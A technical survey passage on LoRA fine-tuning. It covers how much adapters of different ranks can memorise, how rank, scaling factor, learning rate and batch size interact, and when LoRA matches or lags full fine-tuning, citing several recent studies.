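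A fixed loss of capacity in each adapter could by itself explain why bits stored per parameter rise with rank. In the 16,000-step runs on the 2.2-million-parameter model, the rank-1 adapter stored 21,100 bits and the rank-16 adapter stored 540,000. Both totals match a constant 2.8 bits per parameter minus a fixed loss of about 13,500 bits, but a straight line fits any two points, so this match doesn't test the explanation. In the short runs on a second small model, with 8.1 million parameters, storage fell from 2.09 bits per parameter at rank 1 to 1.85 at rank 16. Slow training may explain that drop, because the learning rate used for the other adapters made training diverge at rank 16.

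Storage per parameter has to fall at high enough ranks, regardless of who is right about low ranks. A full-rank adapter on a square matrix has twice as many parameters as the matrix but can't represent any more changes than updating the matrix directly. For any invertible r × r matrix M, replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A leaves the product BA unchanged, so r² of the adapter's r(d_in + d_out) parameters are redundant. For a 192 × 192 matrix, that is 4% of them at rank 16 and 50% at rank 192.

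Storage per parameter could thus rise over the first few ranks, where the initial overhead dominates, and fall later. Engram illustrates its accounting with a rank-6 adapter on a single MLP layer, which stored 6.67 of 6.75 kilobytes (98.8%) after 3,981 steps. Because the adapter stored nearly all its data, it may have had room for more, so this example doesn't help decide between the two accounts. A better test would use one base model and both kinds of data, with long training at ranks from 1 to several hundred.

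### A power law, and the difference between storage and recall

Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, studied memorisation in larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with adapters on only one or two layers. One dataset was a long text in which they replaced between 0 and 100% of the tokens with random ones. The other was a phone book of names and numbers. They varied the rank r and the number of tokens ℓ to memorise, and fitted the drop in average loss per token with a formula they call the parametric memory law:

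ΔL(r, ℓ) = C · r^α · ℓ^(−β) + b

Here C, α and β are positive and b is a constant. The fit explains more than 98% of the variation in each setting.

If an adapter stored a fixed number of bits per parameter and always used its full capacity, α and β would both be 1 and b would be 0. The total drop in loss, ℓ · ΔL, would equal C · r, so doubling the rank would double the length of text that the adapter could learn equally well. An α below 1 would mean diminishing returns to rank, as Engram claims. Xu and colleagues give no fitted values for the exponents, so their law shows a regular relationship but doesn't settle whether returns diminish. They also left out runs with a final loss of 0.69 or lower. The law therefore describes adapters that have not learned their text well. It would not hold for an adapter with spare capacity, because loss cannot drop below zero.

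The threshold of 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, which is the loss on a token with probability 1/2. Above that probability, the correct token must be the most likely one, so a model that always picks the most likely token will get it right. Below it, the model may pick a different token, even if the average loss over the text is low. For example, if a text of 1,000 tokens has 999 with a probability of 0.999 and one with a probability of 0.01, its total loss is only about 8 bits, but the model will probably get the one hard token wrong and may then get everything after it wrong too. In one set of runs, a single position accounted for 28% of the first errors, and such positions stayed difficult even when the rank increased.

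Xu and colleagues therefore tried a training method that ignores every token to which the model already assigns a probability above 1/2. The table shows the percentage of random tokens that Qwen3-8B reproduced correctly, averaged over texts of 50 to 10,000 tokens.

| Rank | Ordinary SFT | Training on hard tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.9 | 19.2 |
| 4 | 27.8 | 29.8 |
| 16 | 33.1 | 47.5 |
| 64 | 40.2 | 91.1 |
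| 128 | 40.0 | 100.0 |

At rank 1, changing the training method made little difference, as expected if the adapter was full. At rank 128, the change raised recall from 40% to perfect in an adapter of the same size, so the adapter had enough capacity but ordinary training did not fully use it. A reader who saw only the middle column might wrongly conclude that ranks above 64 add no capacity.

### Attention or MLP

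The same number of parameters can store more in one part of the model than in another. On their 2.2-million-parameter model, Tan and colleagues compared a rank-8 adapter on the attention matrices with a rank-5 adapter on the MLP matrices. Both have roughly 37,000 parameters, but the MLP adapter stored 1.5 times as much. The difference was larger in the earlier 16,000-step runs, where the MLP adapter stored 2.43 bits per parameter and the attention adapter stored 1.30. The gap seems to have narrowed with longer training, which suggests that part of it arose because attention adapters learn more slowly.

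On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the MLP adapter stored more than four times as much as the attention adapter, but this comparison is less reliable because attention adapters there were sensitive to the learning rate. At a rate of 0.003, an attention adapter with 406,000 parameters had stored 21% of 1,200 sequences after 4,000 steps and none after 8,000, while an MLP adapter of about the same size reached 94% after 16,000. Losing sequences it had already stored shows that the attention adapter had a training problem, and the researchers note that other optimiser settings might narrow the gap.

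Thinking Machines Lab found the same ordering on real data with much larger adapters. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attention-only adapter of rank 256 (0.25 billion parameters) learned less well than an MLP-only adapter of rank 128 (0.24 billion). The ordering also held for SFT on a small reasoning dataset, for reinforcement learning on math problems, and for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the MLP blocks.

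Storage can hardly explain the results on small datasets, because either adapter had far more room than it needed. Thinking Machines Lab suggests another cause. Early in fine-tuning, how much learning one token changes the prediction of another depends on the dot product of their gradients, summed over all the trained weights. Layers with more parameters usually contribute more to that sum, and most of a transformer's parameters are in its MLP layers. An adapter on those layers can therefore imitate the early stages of full fine-tuning, unlike an attention-only adapter.

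Allen-Zhu and Li's pretraining experiments are also evidence against a hard limit on how much attention layers can store. Even models without any MLP layers stored close to 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times. However, all the weights in those models were trained from scratch, whereas an adapter has to work with the base model's weights frozen.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether adapting attention as well as the MLP helps. Thinking Machines Lab and Biderman and colleagues saw no further benefit, but the paper that introduced QLoRA, a memory-saving version of LoRA, reported that adapting both was best. All three found attention alone the weakest choice. Choices that improve learning can also increase the risk of leaking private data. In the earlier version of their paper, Tan and colleagues hid random secrets in a document collection and trained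 three adapters of about 1.65 million parameters on it, each with a different placement. The placement that stored the most bits about the training text also made the secrets easiest to extract.

### A storage budget

These measurements allow a rough check of whether an adapter is big enough for a dataset. A rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters. At 2 bits each, it can hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes.

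Thinking Machines Lab estimates that memorising a typical text dataset takes about 1 bit per token. The estimate comes from adding up the training loss during the first pass through the data. This sum is the length of a message that would transmit the dataset to someone who has the same starting model. The sender encodes each example with the current model, and both sides then train on it in the same way before moving to the next. The message's length is an upper bound on the number of bits needed to memorise the whole dataset.

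By this count, N tokens cost about N bits, and the adapter has room for 80 million tokens:

| Dataset | Tokens | Parameters needed at 2 bits each | Approximate rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 answers of 500 tokens | 5 million | 2.5 million | 1 |
| 100,000 answers of 500 tokens | 50 million | 25 million | 10 |
| 1,000,000 answers of 500 tokens | 500 million | 250 million | 100 |

The calculation overestimates the capacity most fine-tuning needs, because it counts the bits required to reproduce every answer word for word. Suppose each answer could have been written in 1,000 equally good ways. Specifying which one the dataset uses takes about 10 bits per answer, or 1 million bits for 100,000 answers. A model that only has to give a good answer, in any wording, doesn't need to store those bits. Random sequences are the extreme case, since they consist entirely of arbitrary choices. In real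 data, an adapter may be able to learn the useful part with a small share of the bits, and Thinking Machines Lab lists the size of that share as an open question.

*Bits That Count* (2026) proposes a measure, excess description length, that counts only the information learned in training that generalises. According to the paper, bringing out an ability the model already has takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one, and sometimes a single example is enough. The paper also reports that the measure predicts when LoRA will fall behind full fine-tuning. If these findings hold, two datasets with the same number of tokens can need adapters of very different sizes, depending on what the model knew beforehand. The training signal also matters. In one comparison by Tan and colleagues, SFT stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples as GRPO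 did at the same accuracy.

A larger adapter also doesn't necessarily store more of a real dataset. In the experiment with hidden secrets, raising the rank from 4 to 16 quadrupled the number of parameters but hardly changed the number of bits stored about the training text. Raising it from 16 to 64 quadrupled the parameters again and increased the stored bits by half.

On the other hand, the budget can overestimate how much an adapter will store in practice. The adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B took 16,000 steps of 64 sequences each, or 320 passes over the 3,200 sequences, to reach 2.22 bits per parameter. After 40 passes, it had stored only about 1.15 bits per parameter. Fine-tuning on a large dataset often makes only one to three passes. An adapter can therefore miss many details in its data while still far from full, and a higher rank would not necessarily have helped it learn them in time.

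## How rank, scaling, learning rate and data size interact

Raising the rank lets an adapter change the model's weights in more directions and fit more data, but depending on the scaling factor, it can also change how far each training step moves the model. A difference in scores between two runs with different rank settings may therefore reflect step size as well as capacity. On a small dataset, extra rank may also let the adapter fit noise in the training examples. So if a higher rank fails to improve scores, or even lowers them, this does not show that the original adapter was large enough.

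### Why the usual factor divides by the rank

LoRA's update (α/r)BA is α times an average. With b₁, …, bᵣ for the columns of B and a₁, …, aᵣ for the rows of A,

(α/r)BA = α · (b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + bᵣaᵣ)/r.

Every b starts at zero, and every a comes from the same random distribution. With Adam, the usual optimiser, the first step moves each trained number by about the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. All r terms therefore have the same expected change, so the expected change in their average does not depend on r. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, the early learning curves were so similar across ranks that the researchers worried a bug was preventing the rank setting from taking effect. The curves for ranks 16 and 256 diverged only gradually.

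Under plain gradient descent at learning rate η, the first step is −η(α/r)²GAᵀA. On average, AᵀA is r times a fixed multiple of the identity matrix, so the expected step is proportional to r(α/r)² = α²/r. Raising the rank from 16 to 256 with α fixed makes the expected step 16 times smaller. Kalajdzievski's rank-stabilised LoRA (rsLoRA) scales by α/√r instead of α/r, so the expected step is proportional to r(α/√r)² = α² at every rank.

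With Adam, however, the factor α/√r makes the first step grow with √r. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, worked out how the learning rate should change to compensate. Let c be the whole factor in front of BA and n the width of the layer. When B starts at zero, a training step changes the layer's output by an amount of order ηcr through the random starting values of A, and of order η²crn through what A has learned since. In a wide layer, the second amount sets the limit. To keep it constant, η has to be proportional to 1/√(crn):

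| Factor c | Best learning rate | Change from rank 16 to rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| constant | proportional to r^(−1/2) | halves |
| proportional to 1/√r (rsLoRA) | proportional to r^(−1/4) | falls by 29% |
| proportional to 1/r (standard LoRA) | independent of r | none |

The derivation simplifies Adam to steps that use only the sign of each gradient, and it assumes one training example and one adapted layer. Even so, the first and last rows match the learning-rate sweeps that Chen and colleagues ran with Llama-3.2-1B on Tulu 3, an instruction-following dataset. In those sweeps, training with the factor 1/r diverged at learning rates only slightly above the best one.

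The first row matters when interpreting other people's experiments because many researchers set α equal to the rank or twice the rank, which fixes c at 1 or 2. If they also use the same learning rate for all ranks, their high-rank adapters take larger steps than their low-rank ones.

### A learning rate ten times higher

Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA works best with a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. A fit to sweeps over 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a factor of 9.8, with no sign that it depends on the model's width. The best rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. For runs shorter than about 100 steps, preliminary evidence pointed to a factor of 15. Changes to the adapter's A matrix have little effect while its B matrix is still close to zero, so a short run ends before the adapter reaches its full learning speed.

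Nobody has a good explanation for the factor of ten between the best learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab tried to derive it by treating a full-rank adapter as equivalent to full fine-tuning. This gave a ratio of the model's hidden size divided by 2α, which is 64 for a hidden size of 4096 and their α of 32. The ratio also depends on how the adapter is initialized. When Chen and colleagues initialized B randomly, set A to zero and used c = 1, the best learning rate was the same at every rank and equal to that of full fine-tuning. A practitioner could use this setup to find a learning rate for full fine-tuning from LoRA runs, which take less compute.

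According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*, people often keep their old learning rate when they switch from full fine-tuning, and then conclude that LoRA works poorly. Results in *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) give an idea of the size of this mistake. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on 100,000 examples per task. These are the scores in percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems:

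| Setting | GSM8K, rank 16 | GSM8K, rank 128 | HumanEval, rank 16 | HumanEval, rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, base learning rate, α = r | 31.5 | 40.3 | 16.0 | 20.1 |
| LoRA, tuned learning rate | 54.3 | 58.8 | 24.4 | 28.7 |
| LoRA, tuned α | 55.3 | 60.0 | 28.7 | 33.5 |
| Full fine-tuning, base learning rate | 60.3 | 60.3 | 32.3 | 32.3 |

In the first row, the rank-16 adapter trails full fine-tuning by 29 points on GSM8K, but tuning the learning rate recovers 23 of them, so the initial gap overstates the lack of capacity. The first row also exaggerates the benefit of rank. Rank 128 leads rank 16 by 8.8 points before tuning and 4.5 after, because setting α = r made the rank-128 adapter take larger steps, which helped at such a low learning rate. The comparison somewhat favors LoRA, since it includes only one learning rate for full fine-tuning.

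### The scaling factor is not a second learning rate

The third row of the table comes from raising α and leaving the learning rate alone. To see why this might differ from raising the learning rate, suppose a training step changes B by ΔB and A by ΔA. The update then changes by

(α/r)(BΔA + ΔB·A + ΔB·ΔA).

Adam makes ΔB and ΔA proportional to η, so the first two terms grow with αη and the last grows with αη². The first two follow the gradient, but the last is a by-product of changing both matrices at once and may point in any direction. Doubling η doubles the ratio of the last term to the other two, while changing α doesn't affect it.

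*The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* reports sweeps with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, in which LoRA again needed about ten times the usual learning rate when α was 16. As α increased, the best learning rate fell and the best achievable loss improved, particularly at high ranks. At the learning rate of full fine-tuning, the best α was roughly proportional to √r. The paper recommends 256√r, which gives 1,024 at rank 16, compared with the 16 or 32 common in practice. It attributes the need for a tenfold learning rate to an α that is too small.

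Thinking Machines Lab also concludes that α and the learning rate are not interchangeable. Multiplying α by ten and dividing the learning rate by ten does not change the initial slope of the learning curve, but A takes ten times as many steps to move away from its random starting values. The two groups disagree about whether this helps. Thinking Machines Lab could not improve on α = 32, and the measured advantage of a large α is mostly modest. Averaged over five benchmarks at rank 128, tuning α gave 44.9% and tuning the learning rate 42.7%.

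The tenfold rule may not hold for every kind of training. Thinking Machines Lab found that it also held in reinforcement learning. But in the GRPO runs of *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization*, a tenfold increase lowered the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 29.1 to 23.3 and barely changed that of a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Large batches

The batch size is the number of examples that contribute to each training step. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, a dataset of worked reasoning, Thinking Machines Lab found that large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. At a batch size of 32, the gap between the two was small and shrank during training. At larger batch sizes it persisted, and a higher rank did not reduce it. The researchers therefore suspect that the gap comes from LoRA's use of a product of two matrices to represent the update,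 rather than from the adapter being too small. Full fine-tuning also did best with small batches on this dataset, so the gap may matter little in practice.

In *Beware of the Batch Size*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained Llama-2-7B on 100,000 maths examples, sweeping the learning rate separately for each batch size. Batch size alone changed accuracy by more than 10 points, and the best value lay between the smallest and largest tested. That value hardly changed between ranks 32 and 256 or between models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, but larger batches remained effective on larger datasets. The number of steps may be one reason, since a single pass over 100,000 examples takes 3,125 steps at a batch size of 32 and only 195 at 512. When Lee and Lee fixed the number of steps instead, larger batches brought diminishing returns. Their experiments compare only versions of LoRA, so they don't test the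 gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning that Thinking Machines Lab reported. They do suggest that batch size can be chosen with less compute by tuning it on a small model with a low-rank adapter and the full dataset.

### When extra rank might overfit

Arunan J's preprint has the most explicit prediction of harm from too much rank. Suppose the best update to a d × d matrix has rank r*, and an adapter of rank r fits n training examples as closely as it can. If r is at least r*, so that no needed direction is missing, the excess loss on new data is of order rd/n, ignoring a logarithm. A rank-r matrix has roughly 2rd free numbers, and noise in the training data disturbs all of them, whether or not the task needs them. Here is the prediction for d = 512, r* = 8 and n = 10,000, with every singular value of the best update equal to 1 and unknown constants left out:

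| Rank | Loss from missing directions | Loss from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 2.20 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 64 | 0 | 3.28 | 3.28 |

The result depends on the doubtful condition on the loss near the best update, and also on bounded inputs and losses, a best update of rank r*, and training that reaches the exact minimum of the training loss. Fine-tuning usually stops well short of that minimum.

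With a penalty on the sum of the update's singular values, the predicted excess loss stays at order r*d/n however high the rank. The preprint also states a lower bound of rd/n for every training method, but this cannot be right when r is well above r*, because the penalised method does better. In a simulation with r* = 4, raising the rank from 4 to 32 increased the excess loss of the unpenalised fit from 0.33 to 1.83, while the penalised fit's excess loss stayed at 0.27.

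Ordinary weight decay may already provide some of this protection. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape*, prove that minimising the loss with a squared penalty on A and B is equivalent to minimising it with a penalty on the sum of the singular values of BA.

Arunan J also tested the prediction on real models, training small text classifiers on 500 examples with seven random seeds per rank and no weight decay. For RoBERTa-base on movie-review sentiment, validation loss was lowest at rank 32, at 0.27, and rose to 0.64 at rank 128, while accuracy fell from 90.0% to 64.8%. But every rank used α = r and the same learning rate. By the rule of Chen and colleagues, the rank-128 adapter should have had half the learning rate of the rank-32 one. A collapse this sudden could well come from unstable training rather than overfitting. The training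 loss would help distinguish them, since it would be high after unstable training and low after overfitting.

An experiment on preference data has the same problem. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, fine-tuned a text-embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, so that statements the same person would endorse end up close together. Each training example was a triplet of an opinion, a statement with the same view in different words, and a statement with the opposite view in similar words. They trained on 750 triplets for 46 steps. They then measured how often the model placed the statement a participant preferred closer to that participant's own text, averaged over 11 datasets from online deliberations:

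| | Untuned | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 65.2 | 67.6 | 68.3 | 68.7 | 67.1 | 63.8 |

At rank 64, the model performed worse after training than before. Blair and colleagues conclude that 750 triplets are too few to determine so many parameters, and that the surplus parameters overwrite what the model had already learned. They tested each rank only once. Five runs of the paper's main configuration varied by about 0.2 points, so the difference between ranks 8 and 16 could be noise, but the drop at rank 64 is too large for that variation to explain.

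It is less clear that overfitting caused the drop. At 16 triplets per step, 46 steps are less than one full pass, so the model never saw a triplet twice and had little chance to memorise it. It could still have become too specialised in the synthetic triplets, which differ from the real statements in the test. The step size may also have caused the drop. Blair and colleagues set α to 3r and kept the learning rate fixed, so c was 3 at every rank. In a separate experiment with a different kind of triplet, their search over settings selected rank 64, with 2,000 triplets and a tenth of the learning rate, and that adapter scored 67.0%, above the untuned model. A rank sweep with the learning rate tuned at each rank would show whether 750 triplets are too few for rank 64.

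### When extra rank helps training

Extra rank can also make a good update easier to find. A spurious local minimum is an adapter that no small change improves, although a better one exists elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues derive a condition that rules such traps out:

r/r* > (2δ/(1 − δ))²

The number δ measures how much the curvature of the loss varies across low-rank directions. If the largest curvature is κ times the smallest, then δ = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), and the condition simplifies to r/r* > (κ − 1)². For κ = 2, any rank above r* is enough. For κ = 3, the adapter needs more than four times the rank of the best update, and for κ = 5, more than sixteen times.

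This extends the earlier guarantee by Kim and colleagues, which covers δ below 1/3 (κ below 2). It applies to a single adapted layer with weight decay and requires some upward curvature in every relevant low-rank direction. These directions can have rank up to r + r*, so raising r can itself increase δ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training may succeed even when the condition fails. Since κ and r* are unknown for a real language model, nobody can use the formula to pick a rank.

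Arunan J's bound concerns the loss on new data and the landscape result concerns the training loss, so the two theories are compatible. In the landscape paper's experiments, extra rank also helped on new data. With an adapter on one query matrix of MPNet, a small language model, validation loss on MultiNLI fell from 0.850 at rank 4 to 0.775 at rank 256, and validation accuracy rose from 62.0% to 67.0%. An adapter on a single matrix is very restricted, so it may have needed the extra capacity. On an image-classification task, the same change in rank lowered the loss by only 0.4%. Higher rank can also reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues cite a Phi-3 model, trained on 15,000 examples, whose accuracy fell from 81.8% to 80.3% when the rank increased from 16 to 32.

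### Choosing a rank for one task

Theory gives no formula for the right rank, so a practitioner has to find it by experiment:

1. Put adapters on all layers, including the MLP matrices.
2. Choose a starting rank. Thinking Machines Lab uses 32 by default and suggests, as a very rough rule for SFT, at least as many adapter parameters as target tokens. Sizing by bits would ask for about half as many.
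3. Keep α fixed and use the factor α/r. With the same learning rate, the first few steps should look the same at every rank. If they don't, the step size is changing with the rank.
4. Sweep the learning rate, for example at 3, 10 and 30 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, with a moderate batch size. Widen the sweep if the best result is at its edge.
5. Double the rank, sweep again, and compare the best runs on training loss and held-out loss. On a 4096 × 4096 matrix, going from rank 32 to 64 adds only about 2% to the computation.

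| After doubling the rank | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Training and held-out loss both fall | Too little capacity | Double the rank again |
| Both stay well above full fine-tuning | Poor optimisation | Smaller batches, more steps, a different α |
| Training loss falls, held-out loss rises | Overfitting | Fewer passes, weight decay, more data or a lower rank |
| Neither changes, and both match full fine-tuning | None | Keep the smaller adapter |

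The training loss has to be measured on a fixed sample of training examples after training ends. During the first pass, training software displays the loss on examples the model has not yet trained on, so this is a held-out loss and cannot reveal overfitting.

In Thinking Machines Lab's runs, low-rank adapters at first followed the same learning curve as larger ones, then kept learning more slowly. The lower the rank, the earlier this happened. Zhang and colleagues mention experiments in which low-rank adapters took longer but reached the same loss. It is therefore worth continuing the smaller adapter's run to see whether it catches up before attributing the gap to capacity. If the losses at the two ranks differ only slightly, both runs need repeating with several random seeds.

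## Where supervised fine-tuning outgrows a small adapter

A large supervised dataset can contain far more information than a small adapter can store, but adapters still match full fine-tuning on many supervised tasks. On others, the gap ranges from a few points that disappear with tuning to a shortfall that persists through 20 billion tokens of training.

### Code and mathematics on Llama-2-7B

The best-known evidence that LoRA can fall short comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, by now an old model, on programming and on mathematics, each in two ways. In continued pretraining, the model predicts the next token of ordinary documents, here up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. In instruction tuning, it learns from questions with answers, here 73 million tokens for programming and 103 million for maths,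 with up to 16 passes through the data. The adapters covered all the attention and MLP matrices. These are the scores in percent after continued pretraining, on HumanEval for the Python runs and GSM8K for the maths runs:

| | Python, 1B tokens | Python, 4B | Python, 20B | Maths, 1B tokens | Maths, 4B | Maths, 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 16 | 14.1 | 15.4 | 16.2 | 16.1 | 16.5 | 15.8 |
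| Rank 64 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 19.6 | 15.0 | 16.4 | 16.3 |
| Rank 256 | 14.3 | 15.9 | 22.4 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 20.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 17.2 | 21.8 | 26.3 | 16.5 | 22.4 | 29.3 |

The starting model scores 14.5% on GSM8K, so full fine-tuning doubled its score. The rank-256 adapter achieved about 40% of that gain. The rank-16 adapter gained 1.3 points, little more than the sampling error on 1,319 test problems. In Python, the rank-256 adapter needed 20 billion tokens to get roughly as far as full fine-tuning did with 4 billion.

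The training settings probably explain part of the gap. After 1 billion tokens of Python, full fine-tuning already led by about 3 points, while the three adapters were level with one another. A lack of capacity should have held back rank 16 well before rank 256, so the settings are the more likely cause of this early gap. LoRA usually needs a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, but the Python runs used the same rate for both, and the maths runs used one only four times as high for LoRA. Limited capacity would produce the differences between ranks that appeared later, but α was twice the rank in all these runs, so the higher-rank adapters also took larger steps. The final Python gap between rank 256 and full fine-tuning amounts to about six of HumanEval's 164 problems, and each setting had only one training run.

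LoRA did much better in instruction tuning. The next table gives scores after four passes through the data, except for full fine-tuning on code, which peaked after eight. The "retained" columns show how much earlier ability the model kept, measured by its average score on three tests of common sense and school science.

| | Code | Retained | Maths | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 16 | 35.8 | 65.2 | 58.0 | 61.6 |
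| Rank 64 | 41.7 | 63.2 | 62.4 | 60.8 |
| Rank 256 | 49.8 | 63.1 | 62.5 | 59.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 49.7 | 44.6 | 64.2 | 59.0 |

On code, rank 256 matched full fine-tuning and rank 16 trailed by 14 points. On maths, rank 64 was within 2 points of full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues suggest that maths problems written in English are closer to the pretraining data than code is. The maths dataset also consists of GPT-3.5's variations on existing problems, some of them from GSM8K's own training set, so it contains less new material than one would expect from 103 million tokens. A more sensitive test on code counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts passes. On that test, full fine-tuning stayed ahead of rank 256 for k below 64.

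When the two models were equally good at code, the rank-256 model retained more of its earlier abilities than the fully fine-tuned one, scoring 63.1 against 44.6. It also forgot less than full fine-tuning with weight decay or dropout, two standard ways of restraining training. In maths, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and retention. After two passes over the training data, it scored 64.1 in maths and 59.9 on retention, while the rank-256 adapter scored 62.5 in maths with the same retention.

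The differences nearly disappeared on Tülu-v2-mix, a general collection of 326,000 conversations, maths problems and other tasks. All three ranks scored within one standard error of full fine-tuning on conversation quality as judged by GPT-4, although that test has only 80 questions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the best scores were all between 50.2% and 50.9%. Rank still mattered on GSM8K, where the best score was 28.0% for rank 16, 33.5% for rank 256 and 32.4% for full fine-tuning.

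### Learning curves from rank 1 to rank 512

Thinking Machines Lab measured loss instead of test scores in its 2025 experiments, because loss gives cleaner trends. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one pass through Tulu 3 and part of OpenThoughts3, using ranks from 1 to 512, and swept the learning rate separately for each setting. For each rank, it plotted the lowest loss that any learning rate reached at each step.

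With full fine-tuning and high-rank adapters, the loss followed nearly the same curve, falling in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Lower-rank adapters fell behind this curve, starting with the lowest ranks. With a 1-billion-parameter model, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other. The researchers think this inconsistency may be random variation.

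They describe limited capacity as slowing learning, not as putting a fixed floor under the loss. The slowdown can still add many training steps. Suppose that the common curve lowers the loss by 0.1 each time the number of steps doubles, and that a low-rank adapter leaves the curve at step 1,000 and then gains only 0.05 per doubling. To lower the loss by 0.2 from its value at step 1,000, full fine-tuning has to continue to step 4,000 and the adapter to step 16,000. To lower it by 0.4, they have to continue to steps 16,000 and 256,000.

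Each rank has a floor, the lowest loss that any adapter of that rank can achieve, so the claim can only be that these runs did not reach it. The rank-16 scores of Biderman and colleagues look more like a plateau. In Python they did not rise between 16 and 20 billion tokens, and in maths they were no higher at 20 billion than at 0.25 billion. But a test score can stay flat while the loss falls, so these results don't prove that the adapter had stopped learning.

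Both studies found that LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning on very large datasets. They also found that on instruction data, LoRA can match full fine-tuning at high ranks but needs a learning rate about ten times higher. They differ on how well LoRA performs at ordinary ranks on ordinary datasets. Thinking Machines Lab concludes that LoRA is good enough for most fine-tuning, whereas Biderman and colleagues found ranks 16 and 64 inadequate for code.

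Part of this disagreement may come from the measurements. A program usually has to be right in every token, so a small difference in loss can become a large difference in test scores. A model that avoids a fatal mistake with probability 0.998 at each token writes a working 200-token program 67% of the time. At 0.996, it does so only 45% of the time, although its average loss is only 0.002 higher.

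Tuning explains another part of the reported gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. In the instruction-tuning sweeps of Biderman and colleagues, LoRA reached at least 90% of its best score only at its best learning rate, while full fine-tuning also reached that threshold at two or three other rates. A study that borrows its learning rates from earlier work is therefore more likely to underestimate LoRA than full fine-tuning. But tuning does not remove the effect of rank. In the later Llama-2-7B runs with a tuned scaling factor, rank 128 matched full fine-tuning on GSM8K, while rank 16 remained 5 points behind.

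### A lag on large-scale reasoning data

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* reports a case where LoRA clearly lagged behind full fine-tuning. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 OpenThoughts3 prompts, with answers written by a larger reasoning model. With full fine-tuning, the model solved 60% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. With a rank-32 adapter, it scored 13% lower, presumably meaning percentage points.

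They connect the lag with their earlier finding that LoRA does worse in large-scale training with big batches. The lag could therefore come from too little capacity or from the batch-size penalty, which extra rank does not reduce. A rank-32 adapter on all the matrices of an 8-billion-parameter model has nearly 90 million parameters, enough to store about 175 million bits. If the answers averaged 5,000 tokens, the dataset would contain 2 billion tokens, so a capacity limit is plausible. Training at several ranks would help separate the causes, but the published result covers only rank 32. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 13 points are about four problems.

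The lag shrank to 6% after a further stage of on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and a stronger model, the teacher, scores each token by the probability it assigns to that token. This method rewards the model for settling on one kind of answer that is likely under the teacher. The adapter may then have fewer arbitrary details of wording to store than when it imitates fixed texts, although nobody has tested this explanation.

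### Packing in new facts

Large text collections mix new facts with new skills. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) studied facts alone in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*. They generated 21,036 questions from DBpedia, a database of facts, and asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each one with several different prompts. The model never answered 14,373 of them correctly and always answered 2,732 correctly. The researchers then trained rank-1 adapters on the MLP matrices for ten passes through the data, with between 1 and 3,000 of the unknown facts.

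The adapters recalled at least 98% of the facts, even when there were 3,000. An adapter of this kind has just under 2 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it can store more than 1,000 bits per fact, far more than a short answer needs. These results don't support the common belief that LoRA can change a model's style but not teach it facts.

When Pletenev and colleagues added ten already known facts for each new one, recall of the 3,000 new facts fell to 48%. When they instead added ten paraphrases of each new question, which gave the same number of training examples, recall was 99%. The adapter was the same size in both cases, so a storage limit can't explain the drop. They attribute it to slower convergence.

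Learning new facts damaged the model's knowledge of old ones. The table shows how many answers became more or less reliable when the training data contained no added paraphrases or known facts. The answers that became more reliable include those about facts in the training data.

| New facts in training | More reliable | Less reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 24.5% |
| 50 | 6.0% | 14.8% |
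| 100 | 6.7% | 17.2% |
| 500 | 9.6% | 19.5% |
| 3,000 | 22.2% | 23.5% |

Training on ten facts did more harm than training on 500, whereas damage from the adapter running out of capacity should grow steadily with the number of facts. After training on ten, the model gave half as many different answers as before, and one of them, the French town of Alençon, appeared 9,393 times. Repeating a handful of examples ten times at a fairly high learning rate had apparently taught the model to prefer certain answers whatever the question.

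Training also made the model less likely to respond that it didn't know the answer. The original model declined to answer 15% of the questions, compared with about 4% after training on one new fact and none after ten. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, tended to fall as the number of new facts grew. Pletenev and colleagues don't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning in their main experiments, so these side effects may come from this kind of training in general rather than from LoRA.

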